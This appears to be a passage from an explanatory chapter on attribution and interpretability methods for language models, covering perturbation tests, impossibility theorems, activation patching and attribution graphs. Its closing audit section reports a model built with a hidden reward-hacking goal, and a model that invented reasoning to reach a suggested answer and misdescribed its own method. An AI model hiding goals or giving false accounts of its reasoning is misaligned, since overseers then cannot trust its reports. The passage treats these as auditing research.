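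Deletion tests also favour scores computed in a similar way to the test, such as leave-one-out scores when k = 1. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) expect a similar advantage for Value Zeroing, which blanks a token's representation inside the network and measures the change in output. They deleted 5 per cent of the tokens at a time, highest scores first, and recorded how often the model's label changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, Value Zeroing had the best average, 0.286, compared with 0.231 for random scores. On Mistral-7B, it came second to attention weights. The advantage is therefore real but limited, probably because the effect of blanking one token at a time is a poor predictor of the effect of deleting many together.

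A method that searched directly for the most damaging deletions would do even better on the test, but its scores would show little beyond which deletions those are. Although that is fine for shortening a prompt, it is weak evidence about how the model processes the intact prompt.

As with erasure scores, deletion creates texts unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, which often leave only a few words. One of Huang and Chan's examples is a negative film review with the phrase "very little positive". A test that kept only "positive" would give the model a text with the opposite meaning. Deleting the same number of random tokens is a useful but imperfect comparison, because removing "the" damages a sentence less than removing its verb.

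### When one score keeps more words than another

Soft perturbation tests try to reduce this damage and to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. They first convert the scores to values between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, the software keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and replaces the others' embeddings with zeros. For soft comprehensiveness, it removes each token with that probability. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities move:

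soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D_keep) / D₀, or zero if this is negative

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

Each D is a Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. D₀ is the distance when every token is blank. Higher is better for both measures.

Huang and Chan point out that keeping each word with a probability equal to its score makes the comparison unfair when methods produce scores with different means. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps 1.07 words on average with the first method's scores and 1.5 with the second's. The second method's scores will usually look more sufficient simply because the model receives more of the text.

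The effect is large in practice, as the table shows for Llama on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
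| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method, and the ranking mostly follows the number of words kept.

The correction raises every score to a power α, which the software chooses so that the average becomes a fixed target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

In the three-word example, the first method's scores are the squares of the second's. The correction therefore turns both lists into the same numbers for any target, so the two methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

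On the film reviews, the correction moves random scores from second place to last on both Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing rises from last place to first on one model and second on the other. Grad-ELLM drops from first place to third on one model and fifth on the other.

In the corrected comprehensiveness results, averaged over five datasets, random scores still did better than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Either many influence scores are poor or the test can't detect good ones, and we can't tell which from these results.

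Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence for the method. On one model, the lead comes entirely from a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without that set, Value Zeroing and attention weights would have the best averages. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, guided by the same measures as the final comparison. When they held the attention weights fixed during the test, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine on one model.

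### Expected evidence, random weights and planted causes

Another approach checks whether the scores highlight the words that ought to matter, such as a verb's subject in the earlier tests. Jacovi and Goldberg object that this measures agreement with people's ideas about the task. A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a faithful score would then fail the test. It would also fail on many of the model's mistakes, where an explanation is most useful. The objection is weaker for grammar, because researchers can change the subject from singular to plural and check whether the model's preferred verb changes too. They should keep only the sentences where it does.

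Weight randomisation tests whether the scores depend on what the model learned in training. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. If the scores barely change, they can't be explaining anything the model learned. For example, a score based only on how rare each word is would stay the same.

Passing this test proves little, since a bad score can also change when the weights do. A score may also fail the test without being wrong. Gradient times input includes the embeddings, so part of the score remains by design if researchers randomise only the later layers. A network may also be most sensitive to the last token both before and after randomisation, in which case similar heatmaps would be correct.

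The most direct test is to train a classifier on data where a rare word always comes with one label, then check whether that word gets a high influence score. ContextCite passed a similar test by locating malicious instructions hidden in a text. Researchers first have to confirm that the model uses the planted cause, for instance by removing it and checking that the output changes. Planted causes also tend to be single and conspicuous, so a method that finds them may still fail when an answer depends on several ordinary words together.

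### Disagreement between methods

Researchers often compare methods with one another because they have no ground truth. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) provide a large comparison in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They then scored how much the question's words influenced the answer and each explanation, and ranked the explanations by how closely the two sets of scores matched.

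Admoni and colleagues did this with both LIME and Integrated Gradients. Across 10,880 questions, the two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. This agreement is no better than chance, although they call it moderate. Two random rankings of five explanations would have the same first choice 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes would overlap by 60 per cent on average.

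This comparison is between rankings of explanations, so it doesn't show that the two methods' word scores are unrelated. Small errors in the word scores could reorder explanations that match the answer about equally well. The disagreement still matters in practice, because when Admoni and colleagues trained a model to produce explanations that matched its answers according to one method, the improvement mostly didn't appear under the other.

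Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since one may measure sensitivity and the other a share of the output. When they disagree, a conclusion based on only one of them may depend on the choice of method. Methods that use the same gradients and baseline can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the scores are right.

### A causal test of SHAP inside GPT-2

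*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested scores against the effects of real interventions. The scores were for features inside GPT-2 Small, not tokens in a prompt. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In this case, the set had 32,768 features for layer 7.

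Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then scored each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction using SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and two gradient methods. For the causal test, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

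On the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated less with the size of the causal effect, at 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for a version of gradient times input. The methods were even worse at predicting whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03, none statistically significant.

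Some of this gap comes from the design, because the scores explain a probe while the interventions measure GPT-2's preference between two words. SHAP's scores are exact for the linear probe, yet their correlation with the size of the causal effect was only 0.26. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses.

The result for direction has a more specific cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals

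feature's weight × (its mean in the 2,000 test sentences − its mean in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between the means is mostly chance, and so is the sign of the average. Without this factor, the probe's weights correlated with the direction of the effect at 0.41.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they also did badly. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between SHAP scores and the effect of removing a feature was 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction on the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 on the other probe.

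Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the one emotional word from a sentence, and another 100 by adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence. They measured how often a feature that had changed scored higher than one that hadn't, where guessing would give 0.5. SHAP's rate was 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions.

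They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. But an added clause is also longer than a deleted word, and it comes at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the features. Inserting and deleting the same word in the same place would show whether the asymmetry is real.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, so its numbers don't apply to prompt tokens, but two of its lessons do. Methods can agree closely with each other and still predict causal effects poorly, and a test of influence scores should examine size and direction separately. Influence scores can also have a problem similar to the probe's, since a score for one output quantity can fail a test that measures another.

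### The impossibility theorem

Better tests can't remove every limit on what influence scores can show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that a large class of these scores can do no better than guessing on some common questions about a model. Two of the theorem's four premises describe the scores, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

Scores are complete if they add up to the real output f(x) minus the baseline output f(x′), as Integrated Gradients scores do. For SHAP, f(x′) is an average over many reference inputs. Scores are linear if an input's score for f + g is its score for f plus its score for g.

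The other two premises are that inputs can vary continuously and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are. The class must include functions that bend, so that a model's values elsewhere don't determine its behaviour near an input.

A case with one input shows why such scores can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1, and compare

A(x) = x and B(x) = 3x − 2x²

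Functions A and B both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so completeness requires the input's score to be 1 for both. But raising the input to 1.1 raises A to 1.1 and lowers B to 0.88.

Suppose someone sees the score of 1 and has to say whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. Whatever rule they use, they say "raise" with the same probability q for both functions, because the score is the same. They are right with probability q for A and 1 − q for B, which averages to one half, the same as flipping a coin.

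With several inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the argument also needs linearity. If a model adds up one function per input, linearity lets us score each function separately. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give zero to any input that a function doesn't use, so each input's score depends only on its own function. We can then replace A with B as the function for any input without changing any score. For SHAP, the two functions must also have the same average over the reference inputs, which a rich class of models allows.

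Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three kinds of question:

- How does the output respond to small changes in an input?
- Does the model rely on a feature that it should ignore?
- Which change would help a person get a different decision?

The second question shows that even a score of zero can mislead. The function x² − x is 0 at both the baseline and the real input, so the input scores zero, but increasing the input from its real value increases the output. An auditor who found a score of zero for an applicant's age couldn't conclude that age had no effect.

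The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that the scores fail for some pairs of models but not necessarily for every real model. It is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that deleting high-scoring tokens hurts the prediction more than deleting random ones. But without further knowledge of the model, a user can't tell whether a given score is misleading.

Words don't vary continuously, so the theorem applies to embeddings but not directly to edits of a prompt. Edits raise a similar problem, though. A high score for "dog" relative to a mask reflects only the outputs with "dog" and with the mask, so the output with "baby" could be anything. Shapley values have the same weakness, as the two-clue examples showed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that for any number of yes-or-no inputs there are functions whose Shapley values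 misrepresent which inputs are relevant.

### What escapes the theorem

The plain gradient, which isn't complete, does distinguish A from B, because their slopes at 1 are 1 and −1. But a slope describes a function at only one point. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what such local information reveals about other inputs in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone left possible.

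By this definition, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and bend immediately afterwards. They become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Similarly, SHAP is informative about decision trees only when their depth is limited. These proofs concern tabular data, not text. The problem is likely to be worse for language models, because users rarely know of any such limit on the model's behaviour.

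*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) shows that SHAP succeeds on every question about a class of models if and only if those models have no interactions between inputs. As a practical check, the paper proposes training a model that adds up one function per input. If this model matches the original model's accuracy, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset; otherwise, users should be wary. Most language tasks would probably fail this check, because negation and repeated clues are interactions.

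Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be uninformative even for models that only add things up. This is compatible with Enouen and Liu's result because they treat SHAP scores as functions known across all inputs, while Günther and colleagues consider the scores for one input or a finite number of them. For example, the functions A and B have the same scores at 1 but not at 1.1, so the scores at 1 alone can't distinguish them. A single heatmap shows the scores for only one input, so the result from Günther and colleagues applies to it.

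An influence score that is correct for one version of a language model may be wrong for the next. If two words nearly always occur together in the training data, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such correlated features can be both faithful to each model and stable across models.

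Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. A single run at 1.1 distinguishes A from B. For a prompt, this means replacing "dog" with "baby" and looking at the new output, with enough samples and a baseline edit to rule out noise. Influence scores can still help choose which words to try first, although lists of high-scoring words helped only a little in the iFlip experiments.

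Direct queries also have a limit. Günther and colleagues prove that if the function can be arbitrarily complex, knowing only that a changed input reverses a decision gives no information about other inputs. The nearest such input is more informative, because no closer input reverses the decision. Searches over prompts can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one, so each new question about the model requires another run.

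## What token scores show about the model's inner workings

Even a score that predicted the result of every possible edit to a prompt would leave open how the model gets from the prompt to its answer. For scores based on removing tokens, the argument has three premises:

1. Computing a removal score takes only the model's outputs, for the original prompt and for altered versions of it.
2. Two networks that compute the same function have the same output for every prompt, including the altered ones.
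3. Two such networks can work in completely different ways internally.

The two networks therefore get identical removal scores, so the scores can't show how either one works. Shapley values, ContextCite's weights and contrastive prompts have the same limitation, since they also depend only on outputs.

### One network adds, the other looks up

Two networks can get the same token scores even though they compute their outputs differently. Suppose one network adds two digits by computing a + b, while another stores a table of 100 answers and returns the entry in row a and column b. For 3 + 4, both output 7. If we replace the 3 with a 0, both output 4, so the 3 gets a score of 3 in each network. By the same reasoning, the 4 gets a score of 4. Because the outputs match for every pair of digits, no edit to the digits can distinguish the two networks.

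Outputs can still be evidence about the mechanism. Given three-digit numbers, the adder might still work while the lookup network has no entry to return. But this test distinguishes the networks only because their outputs differ on these numbers, and a larger table would make them agree again.

For many purposes, the model's inner workings don't matter. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's gender changes a model's diagnosis is asking about outputs, so it should judge two models with the same outputs the same way. The mechanism matters more to someone who has to predict how the model will respond to untested inputs.

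### Where gradients and relevance propagation differ

A gradient seems to come from inside the network, because the software computes it by working back through the layers. But for a tiny step h, the slope with respect to a is approximately

[f(a + h, b) − f(a, b)] / h

which contains only outputs. What distinguishes it from a removal score is that it uses outputs for inputs such as 3.01, which may not correspond to any real token.

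Suppose the lookup network blends neighbouring entries when an input falls between two rows. For 3.5 + 4 it returns 7.5, halfway between 7 and 8. It now gives the same sum as the adder for every input, so both networks' outputs have a slope of 1 with respect to each input. For 3 + 4, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero therefore gives scores of 3 and 4 in both networks. A scoring method is implementation invariant if it always gives identical scores to networks with identical outputs, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* presents this as a requirement for any good score.

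If the lookup network instead rounds its inputs to the nearest row, its gradients are zero and so differ from the adder's, although both networks still get every sum right. Even then, we can't conclude from the zero gradients that the network uses a table, because a network that rounded its inputs and then added them would have zero gradients too.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give different scores to networks that produce the same output for every input, because it computes the scores from each network's internal operations. In the adder, it splits the output of 7 into 3 and 4. The lookup network multiplies the stored 7 by a row weight and a column weight, both equal to 1. AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally, so the row and the column get 3.5 each, and so do the two digits if we credit the row to the first and the column to the second.

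So LRP can respond to a real internal difference, but nobody could infer a table from the scores 3.5 and 3.5, which come from AttnLRP's convention for products. LRP scores also depend on how the method treats constants. For the two networks that always give the same output but get different DeepLIFT scores, a version of LRP that ignores constants when it divides relevance gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. A version that assigns constants their share of the relevance gives 3 and −1 for both.

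*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that explanations shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training happens to reach. This argument is convincing for explanations of a model's behaviour, but less so for explanations of its mechanism. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that it doesn't address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

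### Activation patching

Experiments that change a network's internals can distinguish the adder from the lookup network. If we change the stored 7 for 3 + 4 to an 8, the lookup network gets that sum wrong and the other 99 right. The adder has no entry for 3 + 4, and changing one of its weights would make it get many sums wrong.

The parts of a language model aren't labelled, so researchers first have to find out which ones matter. A much-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model scores the right name above the other name in 99.3 per cent of them. The average logit difference between the two names is 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

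Ferrando and colleagues used sentences of this kind to test ALTI-Logit, and counted a score as correct if it singled out the indirect object's earlier mention. That is a reasonable test of a token score, but it doesn't explain why the model copies "Mary" rather than "John", which also appears earlier, and twice.

Activation patching copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

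1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which "Mary" replaces the second "John". The correct answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the output saved from the original prompt.

Write LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the head is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD original − LD corrupted)

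Suppose LD is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and −0.7 after patching. The effect is 2.8 / 7 = 0.4, so restoring this head recovers 40 per cent of the difference. Repeating the patched run for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads produces a map of where the relevant information is.

Wang and colleagues mostly copied in the other direction, from a prompt with three unrelated names into the normal run, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They also restricted each change to particular routes through the network. This technique, called path patching, separates what a head contributes directly to the logits from what it does through other heads. It led them to 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure:

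- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
- At the end of the prompt, "inhibition" heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
- "Name mover" heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

A contrastive token score could have shown that the second "John" favours "Mary", but not that it does so by redirecting attention in later layers, or that the position of the repeated name matters more for this than the name itself.

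The procedure should work less well when both names occur twice, because repetition no longer distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases in which GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found these prompts by trial and error, but they chose them using their account of the model's inner workings.

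Wang and colleagues' account is incomplete. They studied only the attention heads, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer.

### The paired prompt decides what patching can find

Patching a state that is the same in both runs changes nothing, so the method can find only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts in the pair above contain a repeated name, so a head that detects only that some name occurs twice would have the same output in both runs and would appear irrelevant. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using three unrelated names in their comparison prompts, so that no name is repeated. If we replaced "Mary" with "Anna" everywhere and kept "John", patching would find heads that carry the recipient's name but not those that determine who the recipient is.

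Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, replacing a name and the cruder method of adding random noise to the name's embedding. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table covers four of the head types that Wang and colleagues had identified, with effects measured by the probability of the correct name.

| Type of head | Number known | Found by replacing the name | Found by adding noise |
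|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Detector of repeated names | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover (lowers the copied name's logit) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each method found five of the 11 heads, but not the same five. Both missed most of the name movers, which produce the answer.

The choice of corruption also affected a well-known claim about factual recall. With noise, the feed-forward blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL appeared crucial for completing sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The peak in their measured effect was two to five times lower, and hardly stood out, when the landmark was replaced with another one. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network because it is unlike anything in training. One head that helps with the name task appeared harmful under noise, apparently because the noise disrupted its normal behaviour. On some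 arithmetic tasks, however, replacement produced sharper peaks than noise did.

They recommend replacement, but patching position by position requires two prompts with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, had to exclude dropped and added words from its patching experiments, leaving only replacements and spelling errors. A real failure may have no natural pair, which Tan and colleagues give as a drawback of using patching to study benchmark errors.

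### Backup heads

To check whether they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent instead of collapsing, because other heads that normally did little or no copying had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers.

This resembles the prompt with two clues, where removing either clue changes nothing. Here the redundancy is inside the network, and the second source of the answer appears only when the first is missing. Someone who judged the name movers by disabling them would conclude that they barely matter, although they supply most of the answer in a normal run. Wang and colleagues guess that dropout causes this redundancy, because it disables random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one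 of them.

Backups also make it hard to know when an explanation is complete. Let M be the full model, C the proposed set of heads, and F the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues require

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every subset K of the proposed heads. In other words, damage to the same heads should have the same effect on the explanation as on the model.

With nothing removed, the 26 heads in the explanation reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. But a search for the most damaging subsets to remove found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the explanation and the model, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. A simpler set without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's normal output, compared with 0.46 for the full set, but did worse when random heads or whole types of head were removed.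 A close match on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation includes everything the model can use.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so knowing which head matters may not reveal what information it carries. Attribution graphs use smaller units called features, internal patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has four main steps:

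1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward blocks with few features active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on a prompt. Keep its attention weights fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation is wrong.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's strength is the feature's activation times its weight on the later feature, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
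4. Remove the weak nodes and arrows, then label and group the rest by looking at texts that activate them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Token scores could show that "Dallas" and "capital" matter, but both words would matter whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised the whole sentence. The graph contained features for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt, as well as a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

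To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, the model suggested asking a pregnant patient about visual disturbances, and the graph contained features for preeclampsia, a diagnosis the prompt never mentions. When they suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented.

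The method also answers the question about adding and looking up. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92, while another used something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. Neither a token score nor the model's own explanation would have revealed the two routes.

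Some graphs are less informative. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) applied several methods to OLMo-2 7B and the prompt "The capital of France is". Token scores highlighted "France". The graph added features with labels such as "country-related terms" and "geographical knowledge", which hardly explain how the model retrieved "Paris".

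### What the graphs leave out

Holding attention fixed removes the most interesting step from some graphs. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. On this prompt, the graph shows little more than a token score would. Holding attention fixed would also hide the inhibition heads' effect on the name movers in the sentence about Mary and John. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, replacement models for a specific prompt still hold attention fixed.

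The graphs also omit inactive features, though the suppression of a feature can help explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations until features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a famous person and an unknown one, so contrastive prompts are also useful for studying the network's internals.

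The graphs also contain error terms, which have no explanation of their own. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on those letters were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successful cases.

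### Does the graph describe the original model?

A version of the same-function argument also applies to graphs. A graph describes the replacement model, which researchers trained to imitate the original's internal outputs, but the two models could produce the same outputs in different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection, pointing out that matching outputs tests only behaviour.

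With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but only because those terms are defined to make up the difference. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports a better match for three open models, with replacement accuracy within 4.7 percentage points of the original under every prompt variation, though similar accuracy doesn't establish a similar mechanism.

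Interventions are better evidence, because they measure how the original model responds. When Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. But the replacement model's response to a change differed more from the original's with each later layer. Their case studies typically changed several features at once and used whichever layer gave the largest effect, so the results confirm the main steps of a graph but not its details.

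*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later paper, identifies a specific way transcoders go wrong. In a small logical network whose true workings were known, the transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A LessWrong post about the same work reports that the usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this. In the Dallas example, a single feature that responds to "Dallas" and adds directly to "Austin" in a later layer would incur less of this penalty than two features, one for Dallas and one for Texas.

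This error hides steps but doesn't invent them, so it casts little doubt on the Texas features, especially since swapping them changed Claude's answer. But a graph that shows only a shortcut is weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate step. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders that write to one layer and transcoders that write to many sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

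A simple graph isn't necessarily accurate either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations, compared two ways of pruning a graph. One kept enough components to preserve the prediction even when an adversary chose how strongly to switch the discarded ones back on. The other skipped this test, and its graphs often looked interpretable and had far fewer components. They may have been simpler because they left out parts that the model needs.

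Other results are more encouraging. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing such research, reports that several groups rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did so for a task in which GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year, though it saw hints that the transcoder broke up the computation differently from earlier accounts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that graphs for the same concept shared a core of features across 100 prompts but varied outside that core. One prompt's graph may therefore be a poor guide to the details of another's, even when the main features recur.

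### Access, cost and scale

Most people can't run these experiments on the models they use, because companies often keep the weights private. What a user can compute depends on what the company provides:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Testing whether an edit changes the answer, using repeated samples |
| Probabilities of a few likely tokens | Logit differences between those tokens, with and without part of the prompt |
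| The network's weights | Gradients, relevance propagation and activation patching |
| The weights and a trained transcoder | Attribution graphs |

The probabilities of the two tokens being compared are enough to compute a contrastive removal score, because they give the logit difference. But if a company returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, the foil may be missing, especially if the model assigns the correct answer a low probability.

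Long prompts are hard to study even with full access to the model. Tan and colleagues note that TransformerLens, a popular package for studying model internals, limits Qwen3 models to 2,048 tokens by default, while the inputs from GAIA2, the benchmark of long tasks in which a model operates software, averaged over 12,000. Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of arrows, and each new model needs its own transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works, and longer to test it.

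Most published tests also use small models. How a model completes the sentence about Mary and John is best understood in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Wang and colleagues took a first look at the next larger version and found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name, so the same account may not hold even there. *ADAG* (2026), which automates graph labelling, ran its main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated some on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but the people who studied it worked for its maker, and it is far less capable than today's leading models.

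### Use in model audits

The clearest success in an audit comes from a test that Anthropic constructed. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal, which was to get high scores by exploiting biases in the reward models used in training. (A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.) Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although the researchers had expected them to be active only when a bias was relevant. These features also received direct input from features for the conversation format.

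Token scores would probably not have revealed this. At best, they might have highlighted the formatting tokens at the start of each turn, which researchers often leave out of heatmaps because of attention sinks. Even then, a high score wouldn't show that the model had connected the format with a hidden goal.

In another case, the model worked backwards from a suggested answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. A token score for that intermediate result might have given a warning by showing strong influence from the suggested answer, which shouldn't affect an honest calculation. The graph also showed how the model used the suggested answer.

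The auditors in the hidden-goal test knew there was a goal to find. Anthropic has also explored audits by AI agents that use interpretability tools, according to its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is very likely to miss important computations, so finding nothing with it is only modest evidence of safety.

A rough calculation shows how modest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the method would detect such a goal a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal becomes

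0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

so the audit has lowered the risk only from 10 per cent to 7.7.
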